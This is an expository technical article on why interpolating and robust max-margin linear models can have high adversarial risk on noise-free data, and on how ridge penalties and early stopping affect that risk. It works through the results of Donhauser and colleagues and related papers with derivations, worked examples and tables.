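# Why maximising the robust margin can overfit on noise-free data

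## Exact fitting, margins and perturbed test inputs

In supervised learning, a program learns a prediction rule from examples, each an input paired with an output. A rule overfits when it does well on these training examples but much worse on new inputs. The usual cause is noise. If some of the training outputs are wrong, a model with enough parameters reproduces the errors along with the pattern. But a model can also overfit when every training output is right, if an adversary can slightly alter the test inputs. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this for two simple models, linear regression and linear classification, in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Researchers had already seen deep networks lose robustness late in training, and had often attributed this to noise.

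### Fitting every example

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, called its coordinates, and there are $n$ training examples. A linear model has one weight per coordinate and computes the score $\langle w,x\rangle = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. In regression, the score is the prediction of a numerical response $y$. In classification, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts it from the sign of the score. The true rule is a linear model with weights $w^*$. The data are noise-free if every training response equals $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ (regression) or every training label equals the sign of $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ (classification). A model interpolates when it fits every training response exactly (regression) or classifies every training example correctly (classification).

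Exact fitting in regression means solving $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, and when there are more coordinates than examples, infinitely many weight vectors generally do this. For example, suppose the true response equals the first of two coordinates, so $w^*=(1,0)$, and the only training input is $(1,2)$, with response 1. The weights that fit are those on the line $w_1+2w_2=1$, which includes the true weights $(1,0)$ as well as $(0,\,0.5)$ and $(-9,\,5)$.

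The minimum-norm interpolator is the point on that line closest to the origin, $(0.2,\,0.4)$. Although the data are noise-free, it gives the useless coordinate twice the weight of the useful one, because the closest point is always a multiple of the training input, here one fifth of $(1,2)$. With more examples, the solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, $\hat w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. It therefore loses any part of the true weights that is orthogonal to every training input.

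Classification leaves more freedom still, since a label fixes only a sign. The margin of a linear classifier on one example is $y\langle w,x\rangle/\|w\|_2$, the distance from the input to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if the input is on the wrong side. The margin of a data set is the smallest over its examples. For a picture, imagine dots of two colours on a sheet of paper and a strip through the origin with one colour on either side. The maximum-margin classifier is the centre line of the widest such strip with no dots inside. The same classifier solves

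$$\min_w \|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

so that, as the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the parallel, maximum margin does for classification what minimum norm does for regression.

A maximum-margin classifier can have a larger margin than the true rule and still misclassify new inputs, even when the training labels are noise-free. Suppose the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the training examples are $(1,2)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2,1)$ with label $-1$. The true rule has margin 1. The maximum-margin classifier has weights in the direction $(3,1)$, which put both examples at distance 1.58 from the boundary. It gets this larger margin by using the second coordinate, which has no effect on the labels, and as a result it misclassifies the new input $(0.2,-1)$.

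### Where training ends up

Few people minimise a norm deliberately, but training by gradient descent can have the same result. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument for why this leads to the minimum-norm interpolator in regression. Each step on the squared loss adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs, and the only interpolator of that form is the one with the smallest norm. An algorithm's tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others is called its implicit bias.

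Classification usually relies on the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$, which no finite weights can bring to zero. Once every example is on the right side, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so their norm grows without bound. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to the maximum-margin direction. When scores are large, the loss on an example is close to $e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}$, so the examples nearest the boundary come to outweigh all others exponentially. Every later step is in effect a combination of those few examples, and the maximum-margin solution is exactly such a combination.

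The starting point does not affect the limit in classification, though it does in regression. Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After $t$ steps the loss has fallen roughly like $1/t$, but the distance to that direction has shrunk only like $1/\log t$. A classifier can therefore have zero training error and a tiny loss while still being some way from the maximum margin, so stopping early gives a different classifier. Other algorithms, such as Adam, can favour other norms.

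Explicit regularisation leads to the same two solutions as the penalty shrinks to zero. With a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, $\lambda>0$, added to the training loss, the minimiser in the one-example regression above is $(1,2)/(5+\lambda)$. It misses the training response for every positive $\lambda$ and tends to $(0.2,\,0.4)$ as $\lambda$ goes to 0. For any number of examples, the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm solution in this limit, which is why Hastie and colleagues call the minimum-norm solution "ridgeless". For the logistic loss, the direction of the penalised solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as $\lambda$ goes to 0, a result Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and colleagues. Interpolation is therefore one end of a path of solutions indexed by $\lambda$, and regularisation helps if some other point on the path predicts better.

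### Errors on perturbed inputs

"Better" needs a measure. The standard risk is the expected error on a fresh input, and the robust risk is the expected error after an adversary has added the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(\langle w,x\rangle,\langle w^*,x\rangle\big),\qquad R_\epsilon(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(\langle w,x+\delta\rangle,\langle w^*,x\rangle\big).$$

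The loss $\ell$ is the squared difference for regression. For classification, it is 1 when the signs disagree and 0 otherwise. The perturbation $\delta$ can change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and can have Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ under the $\ell_2$ norm.

For a deep network, finding the worst perturbation is a hard search. For a linear score it takes three lines. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit,

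$$\langle w,x+\delta\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle+\langle w,\delta\rangle,$$
$$\langle w,\delta\rangle\ \ge\ -\sum_j|w_j||\delta_j|\ \ge\ -\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|\ =\ -\epsilon\|w\|_1,$$
$$\text{with equality when } \delta_j=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\text{ for every } j.$$

The adversary can lower the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and can always reach this bound. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces the second line and the largest reduction is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. In each case, the largest reduction is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear score.

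In high dimension, the effect of a perturbation can depend greatly on which norm bounds it. A linear classifier with a single weight of 1 and one with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each both have Euclidean norm 1, so their scores have the same spread on inputs with independent standard normal coordinates. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 100, so changing every coordinate by at most 0.01 can move the first score by up to 0.01 and the second by up to 1, which is the standard deviation of both scores.

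The same formula gives a classifier's margin on attacked data. This robust margin is the smallest value over the training set of $(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_*)/\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, and the robust max-margin classifier maximises it. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss on worst-case perturbed training inputs, tends towards this classifier when the perturbed data are still separable. An $\ell_2$ attack reduces every classifier's margin by the same $\epsilon$, so their ranking does not change. An $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces the margin more for classifiers that spread their weight over many coordinates, but the true rule still does not always have the largest robust margin. In the two-example data set above, with $\epsilon=0.5$, the direction $(3,1)$ has robust margin 0.95 and the true rule has 0.5.

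What counts as noise also depends on whether perturbations are consistent or inconsistent. A consistent perturbation leaves the output of the true rule unchanged, which in linear models means $\delta$ is orthogonal to $w^*$. An inconsistent perturbation is limited only in size, so it may move an input across the true boundary.

Suppose again that the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and let $\epsilon=0.5$ in every coordinate. An inconsistent perturbation can move a training input $(0.3,-0.5)$ with label $+1$ to $(-0.2,-0.5)$. The true label there is $-1$, but adversarial training still uses the label $+1$, which has the same effect as adding the new point to the training set with the wrong label. A consistent perturbation may change only the second coordinate, so the label stays correct.

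Donhauser and colleagues report that when the true rule depends on one standard normal coordinate, inconsistent perturbations at $\epsilon=0.1$ make about 8% of the training labels wrong, which is the share of normal draws that fall within 0.1 of zero. Training can therefore add noise to a data set with perfect labels, and anyone who wants to show that overfitting happens without noise has to rule this out. Consistent perturbations do so, but only in a thought experiment or a simulation, because the person doing the training would have to know the direction of $w^*$ in advance. They are less artificial for testing. They match the usual idea of an attack on an image classifier, a change too slight to alter what the picture shows, and the true rule has zero robust risk under them. With consistent perturbations, the damage formula includes only the part of $w$ orthogonal to $w^*$ under an $\ell_2$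 limit, and also under an $\ell_\infty$ limit when the true rule depends on a single coordinate.

### Why exact fitting looked harmless

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that test error can fall a second time once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U as a model gains parameters, falling while the model is too simple and rising once it starts to fit accidental patterns in the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained models with growing numbers of random features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just interpolate the data, and then fell below the bottom of the U. They named the whole curve double descent. Their explanation was that a larger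 model has more interpolators to choose from, so the smallest norm among them is smaller, and favouring a small norm works well for problems like these.

Hastie and colleagues derived the second descent exactly for linear regression. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the responses carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to

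$$\|w^*\|_2^2\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{d/n-1}\qquad\text{for } d>n.$$

The first term is the part of the ground truth that cannot be determined from $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions. It does not depend on noise and grows with $d/n$. The second term is the error from fitting noise. It becomes very large near $d=n$, then shrinks toward zero as $d/n$ grows, because the solution can spread the noise thinly over many weights.

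We can compare this with the lowest risk a ridge penalty can achieve. *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (2019) quotes a formula by Dobriban and Wager for the risk at the best possible $\lambda$, with normally distributed true weights. With $\|w^*\|_2=1$ and noise variance 0.2, the two formulas give the following standard risks. A model that always predicts 0 has risk 1.

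| $d/n$ | Minimum norm, no noise | Minimum norm, with noise | Best ridge penalty, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 2.091 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.922 | 0.918 |

Close to $d=n$ the penalty removes four fifths of the error. At $d/n=10$ it removes less than half a percent, though neither method has learned much at that ratio. Without noise, the best ridge risk equals the figure in the second column, so the penalty gains nothing at any ratio.

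Research on benign overfitting strengthened the case for exact fitting by showing that a model can fit noisy data exactly while its standard risk still approaches the best possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator achieves this. The inputs must have many more directions of low variance than there are examples. The interpolator can then fit the label noise along those directions, where it barely affects predictions on fresh inputs.

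Classifiers can do the same. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, bounded the test error of the maximum-margin classifier by the share of wrong labels plus a term that vanishes when the two classes are far enough apart for the dimension. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, give a reason. Training inputs in high dimension are often nearly orthogonal. The maximum-margin classifier is then close to a plain average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so a few wrong labels have little effect on it.

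These results do not hold in every setting. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) showed that benign overfitting generally fails in regression when the true relation is not linear. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) found that it can fail for interpolators with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, even on well-behaved data.

Still, two expectations became common. One was that regularisation helps little once $d/n$ is large. In some cases the best $\lambda$ was even zero or negative. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) summarises Kobak and colleagues' explanation that when a few high-variance coordinates carry most of the signal, the many low-variance ones already act like a ridge penalty, so adding an explicit penalty can be too much. The other expectation was that exact fitting does harm only by fitting noise. In the setting of the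 table, the best penalty on the summed squared error is $d\sigma^2/\|w^*\|_2^2$, which is zero when $\sigma^2=0$. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) takes this formula from Nakkiran and colleagues.

All of these results concern the standard risk. An attack magnifies errors in the weights, so it was reasonable to guess that an adversary would make noise more harmful. It was much less clear why an adversary should make a ridge penalty useful when there is no noise to suppress. If the minimum-norm interpolator does badly on noise-free data, the obvious explanation is its preference for small weights, which are already too small without a ridge penalty. The true weight vector $w^*$ also interpolates noise-free data, so the norm of the minimum-norm solution can't exceed that of $w^*$. In the model of Hastie and colleagues, its squared norm is only $n/d$ times that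 of $w^*$.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a noise-free regression problem with one strong direction, which alone determines the response, and 50,000 weak ones. The minimum-norm interpolator's weights are too small, and it needs 500 examples to cut its test error to about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The best combination of the training inputs reaches that error with about 15 examples, using larger weights that overshoot every training response.

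In the experiments and proofs of Donhauser and colleagues, a heavier ridge penalty lowers the robust risk. This is evidence against the idea that a small norm is a poor preference, because then penalising the norm more heavily should make the predictions worse, with or without an attack.

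## Minimum-norm linear regression on noise-free data

A ridge penalty can lower the robust risk on noise-free data because smaller weights reduce the effect of an attack on the prediction. Donhauser and colleagues calculated the size of this benefit in linear regression. Their inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, the responses are noise-free, and the model trains on unperturbed inputs. At test time, an adversary adds a consistent perturbation, meaning one orthogonal to the true weights $w^*$, of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. The restriction to consistent perturbations comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), which also analysed minimum-norm regression on noise-free data.

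They did not train on perturbed inputs. Consistent perturbations would have revealed the direction of $w^*$, and they argue that inconsistent ones would have stopped the model from interpolating. However, interpolation is sometimes still possible, since *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proved that adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator if the attack is small enough.

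### Errors along and across the true weights

Let $w^*$ have length 1, and split the weights $w$ into a part $w_\parallel$ along $w^*$ and a part $w_\perp$ orthogonal to it. The parallel error $a=\|w^*-w_\parallel\|_2$ is the amount by which the model misses the true weights along their own direction. The orthogonal error $b=\|w_\perp\|_2$ is the length of the weights that should not be there at all. On an attacked input, the prediction is off by

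$$\langle w,x+\delta\rangle-\langle w^*,x\rangle=\langle w-w^*,x\rangle+\langle w_\perp,\delta\rangle.$$

Only $w_\perp$ appears in the last term, because $\delta$ is orthogonal to $w^*$. The adversary can give this term any value between $-\epsilon b$ and $\epsilon b$, and maximises the error by choosing the endpoint with the same sign as $\langle w-w^*,x\rangle$. The worst squared error on $x$ is therefore $(|\langle w-w^*,x\rangle|+\epsilon b)^2$.

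It remains to average over inputs. The quantity $\langle w-w^*,x\rangle$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $a^2+b^2$, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation. Expanding the square gives

$$R_\epsilon(w)=(a^2+b^2)+2\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;b\sqrt{a^2+b^2}+\epsilon^2b^2.$$

The bracket is the standard risk, in which both errors count equally. Both terms added by the attack contain a factor $b$, so they disappear when $w$ points along $w^*$. The middle term comes from the adversary adding to an existing error. For small attacks it is the larger of the two, since it grows with $\epsilon$ and the other grows with $\epsilon^2$.

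The regression with one training example from the previous section shows the effect of a ridge penalty. The true weights were $(1,0)$ and the minimum-norm interpolator was $(0.2,\,0.4)$, so $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$. The interpolator's standard risk is 0.80, and its robust risk at $\epsilon=0.4$ is 1.05. A model that always predicts 0 has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so its risk is 1 with or without an attack. The interpolator therefore has a lower risk than this model on ordinary inputs but a higher risk on attacked ones. A ridge penalty with $\lambda=5$ halves the interpolator's weights to $(0.1,\,0.2)$, which raises the standard risk to 0.85 but lowers the robust risk to 0.97.

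### The limit for large data sets

With more examples, the two errors depend on the training inputs that happen to be drawn. In high dimension, this dependence averages out. Theorem 3.1 of Donhauser and colleagues concerns the ridge solution $\hat w_\lambda$, which minimises the mean squared training error plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. As $d$ and $n$ grow with $d/n$ tending to a constant $\gamma$, its robust risk tends, with probability 1, to

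$$\mathcal R_\lambda+\epsilon^2\mathcal P_\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\,\mathcal P_\lambda\mathcal R_\lambda},$$

where

$$\mathcal R_\lambda=\lambda^2m'(-\lambda)+\sigma^2\gamma\big(m(-\lambda)-\lambda m'(-\lambda)\big),\qquad \mathcal P_\lambda=\mathcal R_\lambda-\lambda^2m(-\lambda)^2,$$
$$m(z)=-\,\frac{z+\gamma-1+\sqrt{(\gamma+1-z)^2-4\gamma}}{2\gamma z}\qquad\text{for } z<0.$$

This is the formula for $R_\epsilon(w)$ with the standard risk $a^2+b^2$ replaced by its limit $\mathcal R_\lambda$, and $b^2$ replaced by its limit $\mathcal P_\lambda$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is zero for now.

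The function $m$ looks opaque, but it is an average. The matrix $X^\top X/n$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue $s$ equal to the mean square of the training inputs along that direction. In the limit, the eigenvalues follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, and $m(z)$ is the average of $1/(s-z)$ over it (its Stieltjes transform). On noise-free data, ridge regression recovers the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the true weights along each eigenvector and loses the fraction $f=\lambda/(s+\lambda)$. Normal inputs favour no direction, so $w^*$ is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, and the errors become simple statistics of $f$:

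$$a\to\lambda m(-\lambda)=\text{mean of }f,\qquad a^2+b^2\to\lambda^2m'(-\lambda)=\text{mean of }f^2,\qquad b^2\to\text{variance of }f.$$

The orthogonal error thus measures how unevenly the estimate shrinks the true weights across directions. If it shrank them by the same fraction in every direction, the estimate would be $w^*$ scaled down, with no orthogonal error.

The minimum-norm interpolator is as uneven as possible. Of the $d$ directions, $d-n$ contain no training input, and there it loses everything ($f=1$). In the other $n$ it loses nothing ($f=0$). The mean of $f$ is then $1-1/\gamma$ and its variance is $(1/\gamma)(1-1/\gamma)$, which gives the interpolator a robust risk of

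$$\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi\gamma}}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\gamma}\Big).$$

Recomputing this requires the limit of $m$ from Hastie and colleagues. For $\gamma>1$, $m(-\lambda)$ grows like $(1-1/\gamma)/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ shrinks. The appendix of Donhauser and colleagues omits this leading term, so their printed limit would give a parallel error of zero.

### Eight dimensions per example

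At $d/n=8$, the interpolator recovers the true weights in one direction out of every eight. Its parallel error is $7/8=0.875$ and its squared orthogonal error is $7/64\approx0.109$, so the standard risk is $0.766+0.109=0.875$. An attack with $\epsilon=0.4$ adds 0.197 through the middle term and 0.018 through the last, so the robust risk is 1.09. The same calculation gives the following values for two ridge penalties and for a model that always predicts 0. The cosine refers to the angle between the estimate and $w^*$.

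| Model, $d/n=8$ | Parallel error $a$ | Orthogonal error $b$ | Standard risk | Robust risk | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.875 | 1.090 | 0.354 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=5$ | 0.925 | 0.200 | 0.896 | 1.023 | 0.350 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=50$ | 0.983 | 0.047 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.338 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |

The penalty makes ordinary predictions steadily worse and attacked predictions better. The same happens at $d/n=2$, where the model has learned more, but the changes are smaller. There, a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$ raises the standard risk from the interpolator's 0.500 to 0.517 and lowers the robust risk from 0.766 to 0.746.

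At high $d/n$, restricting the adversary to consistent perturbations has little effect on the interpolator's figures. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) analyses the same estimator under perturbations limited only in size. Its formula uses the full length of the weights in place of $b$. At $d/n=8$ that length is 0.354, slightly more than the orthogonal error of 0.331, and the robust risk is 1.11.

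### Why the penalty helps without noise

The ridge penalty cannot lower the standard risk on these data. On noise-free data, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of $w^*$ onto the span of the training inputs, so it is the closest point in that span to $w^*$. Every ridge solution lies in the same span. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, the standard risk is the squared distance to $w^*$, so no ridge solution can have a lower risk than the interpolator.

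The same fact explains why a small penalty barely raises the standard risk. Moving a short way within a span from its closest point changes the squared distance only in proportion to the square of the step, so the standard risk starts out flat as $\lambda$ rises from zero. The squared orthogonal error, however, begins to fall at the rate $2/\gamma^2$ per unit of $\lambda$ in the limit of Theorem 3.1. Since the attack's contribution depends on the orthogonal error, some positive penalty lowers the robust risk for every $\epsilon>0$ and every $d/n>1$, even without noise.

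Donhauser and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that for large $d/n$ the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error grows, and that the robust risk weights the orthogonal error more heavily. In the table above, going from no penalty to $\lambda=5$ cuts the length of the orthogonal error by 0.131 and adds 0.050 to the length of the parallel error. But the squared orthogonal error falls by only 0.069, while the squared parallel error grows by 0.091. The squared parallel error must grow by more because the two squares sum to the standard risk, which the penalty raises. Even for lengths, the claim holds for small penalties only when $d/n$ is above 2. Only the heavier weighting always holds, and it is the only reason given in *Surprising benefits of ridge regularization for noiseless regression*, a workshop poster by Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues that plots squared errors.

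Much of that weighting comes from letting the adversary see each test input before choosing a perturbation. Donhauser and colleagues also use the robust risk to measure performance when test inputs come from a shifted distribution. They prove that it is an upper bound on the worst risk when the mean of the inputs moves by up to $\epsilon$ in a direction orthogonal to $w^*$. But a shift shared by all inputs cannot match the sign of the error on each one, so the middle term averages to zero and the worst risk is only $a^2+b^2+\epsilon^2b^2$. At $d/n=8$ and $\epsilon=0.4$, replacing the interpolator with the $\lambda=5$ solution lowers the robust risk from 1.09 to 1.02 but raises the risk under the worst shift from 0.893 to 0.903.

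A small enough penalty still helps against such a shift, but the best one gains only about 0.002. In general, a shift can even change the sign of the best penalty. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) derived conditions for this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* and found that a negative penalty can be best even when the training inputs have equal variance in every direction.

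### Simulations with 1,000 examples

Donhauser and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic training sets of 1,000 examples with $d/n$ up to 6. They ran gradient descent from zero weights for 2,000 steps, raising the step size gradually over the first 250 because training was otherwise unstable at high $d/n$. They then computed the robust risk at $\epsilon=0.4$ exactly from the formula. The simulated risks lie close to the theoretical curves, both for noise-free responses and for noise of variance 0.2.

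The theorem gives these robust risks, with the best ridge penalty chosen separately for each entry:

| $d/n$ | Interpolator, no noise | Best ridge, no noise | Interpolator, with noise | Best ridge, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 1.130 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 1.019 | 0.955 | 1.148 | 0.977 |
| 6 | 1.073 | 0.990 | 1.154 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 1.090 | 0.999 | 1.151 | 1.000 |

Noise adds to the orthogonal error and, in the limit, does not change the parallel error. The penalty therefore helps far more with noise at $d/n=2$, where it lowers the robust risk by 0.27, compared with 0.02 without noise. As $d/n$ rises to 8, the interpolator fits noise with smaller weights, and the reduction with noise shrinks to 0.15, while the reduction without noise grows to 0.09. More than half of the benefit of regularisation at $d/n=8$ would therefore remain if every response were exact. This is good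 evidence against the view that regularisation helps robustness only by suppressing noise.

These figures describe a typical training set. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) compares how often interpolation and ridge regression give a risk far from the limit because of an unlucky training set. A convergence theorem does not determine this frequency.

The best penalties are also hard to find in practice. Donhauser and colleagues chose them by computing the true robust risk. As a practical substitute, they suggest cross-validation, which tests the model on held-out training examples. Ordinary cross-validation would not work here because it estimates the standard risk, which on noise-free data is lowest with no penalty. One would have to attack the held-out examples as well, and a consistent attack requires knowing the direction of $w^*$.

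### Shrinkage and direction

Ridge regression appears to lower the robust risk by shortening the weights rather than by improving their direction. In the table for $d/n=8$, the length of the weights falls from 0.354 without a penalty to 0.213 at $\lambda=5$ and 0.050 at $\lambda=50$. Their cosine with the true weights falls from 0.354 to 0.350 and then to 0.338, so their direction gets slightly worse.

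This is true of any noise-free data set. The minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of $w^*$ onto the span of the training inputs, which makes a smaller angle with $w^*$ than any other direction in that span. All ridge solutions lie in the same span, so no penalty can improve on the interpolator's direction. In the extreme case of the regression with one example, the penalty only rescales the weights.

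A direct test is to multiply all the interpolator's weights by a positive constant, which leaves its direction unchanged. At $d/n=2$, multiplying by 0.75 gives a robust risk of 0.728, lower than the 0.746 of the best ridge penalty. At $d/n=8$, multiplying by about one sixth gives 0.997, against 0.999 for ridge. In the setting of the theorem, the interpolator rescaled to the length of any ridge solution does at least as well as that solution. This is because, of two weight vectors with the same length, the one at the smaller angle to $w^*$ has both the lower standard risk and the smaller orthogonal error.

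The value of shrinkage depends on how much the model has learned. At $d/n=2$ the shrunken interpolator is still a useful predictor, with a robust risk well below 1. Shrinkage lowers that risk by 5%, which is worthwhile if squared error under attack matters. At $d/n=8$ shrinkage lowers the risk from 1.09 to 0.999, but almost all of that improvement comes from pulling the predictions close to 0. The best penalty, about $\lambda=60$, gives a model only 0.14% better than one that always predicts 0. The interpolator's robust risk is above 1 once $d/n$ exceeds about 3.6, so beyond that point any method that pulls its predictions far enough towards 0 will look like an improvement.

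Donhauser and colleagues observe that the best penalty increases with $d/n$ and conclude that models with more excess parameters need stronger regularisation. In the noise-free case at $\epsilon=0.4$, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.2 at $d/n=2$, 3.5 at $d/n=4$, 15 at $d/n=6$ and 60 at $d/n=8$. It rises because the estimate should be shrunk further towards 0 as $d/n$ grows. Once $d/n$ exceeds $\pi/(2\epsilon^2)\approx9.8$, no finite penalty beats predicting 0.

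The shrinkage is nevertheless a response to having too few examples, since the true weights have zero robust risk under consistent attacks of any size. If attacks are limited only in size, a large one can make shrinkage worthwhile even with unlimited data. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) studies this case. For inputs with equal variance in every direction and true weights of length 1, its formula makes the true weights the best linear model up to $\epsilon\approx0.80$. Beyond that, a shortened copy does better, and above about 1.25 the best model always predicts 0. The paper also proves that gradient descent started from zero passes through the best model on its way to the true weights, so stopping at the right moment is optimal. At $\epsilon=0.4$ the true weights are themselves the best model, so neither stopping early nor adding a penalty would help.

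Theorem 3.1 is also about only one interpolator. The true weights interpolate the data too, and their robust risk is zero. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) makes the general point that results about particular interpolators leave open whether others are more robust. Theorem 3.1 shows that the smallest weights that fit the data exactly can still be too large for attacked inputs, even though they are smaller in norm than the true weights.

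The same remedy can't work for a classifier, because halving all the weights doesn't change the sign of any score, whether or not the input is attacked. If a ridge penalty improves the robust risk in classification, it must do so by changing the direction of the weights.

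## The robust max-margin classifier when the true rule uses one input

In adversarial training, a ridge penalty changes the direction of a classifier's weights, and the new direction performs better on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021) presented this result in a workshop paper, *Maximizing the Robust Margin Provably Overfits on Noiseless Data*. The longer paper by Donhauser and colleagues that contains Theorem 3.1 has the full proof and more experiments.

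### The training problem and the two risks

The inputs have $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, as in the regression problem, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The true weights are therefore $w^*=(1,0,\dots,0)$. An adversary may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, both in training and at test time. Training minimises the logistic loss on the worst perturbed inputs plus a ridge penalty:

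$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i+\delta\rangle}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

A consistent perturbation cannot touch the first coordinate. If $w_\perp$ stands for all the weights except the first, the worst consistent perturbation lowers every $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ by $\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_1$. The loss on example $i$ is then $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, with

$$m_i=y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_1.$$

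Dividing $m_i$ by $\|w\|_2$ gives the robust margin on example $i$. For inconsistent perturbations, the full norm $\|w\|_1$ replaces $\|w_\perp\|_1$. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, or as gradient descent without a penalty continues, the solution's direction approaches that of the robust max-margin classifier.

In classification a model only has to get the signs right, so it can often interpolate even the perturbed data. With consistent perturbations and noise-free labels it always can, because the true rule has $w_\perp=0$ and the perturbations don't change its output. Donhauser and colleagues chose a true rule with a single non-zero weight because this kind of training penalises the $\ell_1$ norm and so favours sparse (mostly zero) weights. If training still goes wrong, the reason cannot be that the method disfavours rules like the true one.

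Since only the direction of $w$ matters, we can set $\|w\|_2=1$. Both risks then depend on just two numbers, the cosine $u=\langle w,w^*\rangle$ and the reach $t=\epsilon\|w_\perp\|_1$, which is the most that the adversary can change a score:

$$R(w)=\frac{\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad R_\epsilon(w)=R(w)+2\int_0^t\phi(x)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{ux}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}\Big)dx.$$

$\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The integral term is the probability that the classifier classifies an input correctly, but with a score so close to zero that the adversary can change the score's sign. A robust classifier therefore needs a small angle to the true weights and a small $\ell_1$ norm outside the first coordinate.

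*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) extends the formula for the reach to true rules that use several coordinates. The reach is then $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ distance from $w$ to the line through $w^*$.

### Risks that rise after the fit is perfect

In the main experiment, Donhauser and colleagues used 1,000 examples with 8,000 coordinates each, so $d/n=8$, and set $\epsilon=0.1$. They solved the training problem for a range of penalties, from heavy to nearly zero. As $\lambda$ falls, the smallest robust margin on the training set rises and eventually becomes positive, at which point the classifier gets every perturbed training input right. Lowering $\lambda$ well beyond this point substantially raised both the standard and the robust risk. In a poster, they note that the penalised classifiers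 have negative robust margins. These classifiers do better on new inputs even though they misclassify some perturbed training inputs.

Gradient descent without a penalty followed the same pattern. Donhauser and colleagues ran it from zero weights for 500,000 steps, doubling the step size every 30,000 steps until step 300,000. The doubling helps because convergence to a maximum-margin direction is slow. Stopping early gave lower standard and robust risks than running to the end. They left a proof for early stopping to future work, so the evidence is the simulation and the close resemblance between the two sets of curves.

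The rise in the standard risk is a clear difference from regression, where a ridge penalty could only make ordinary predictions worse.

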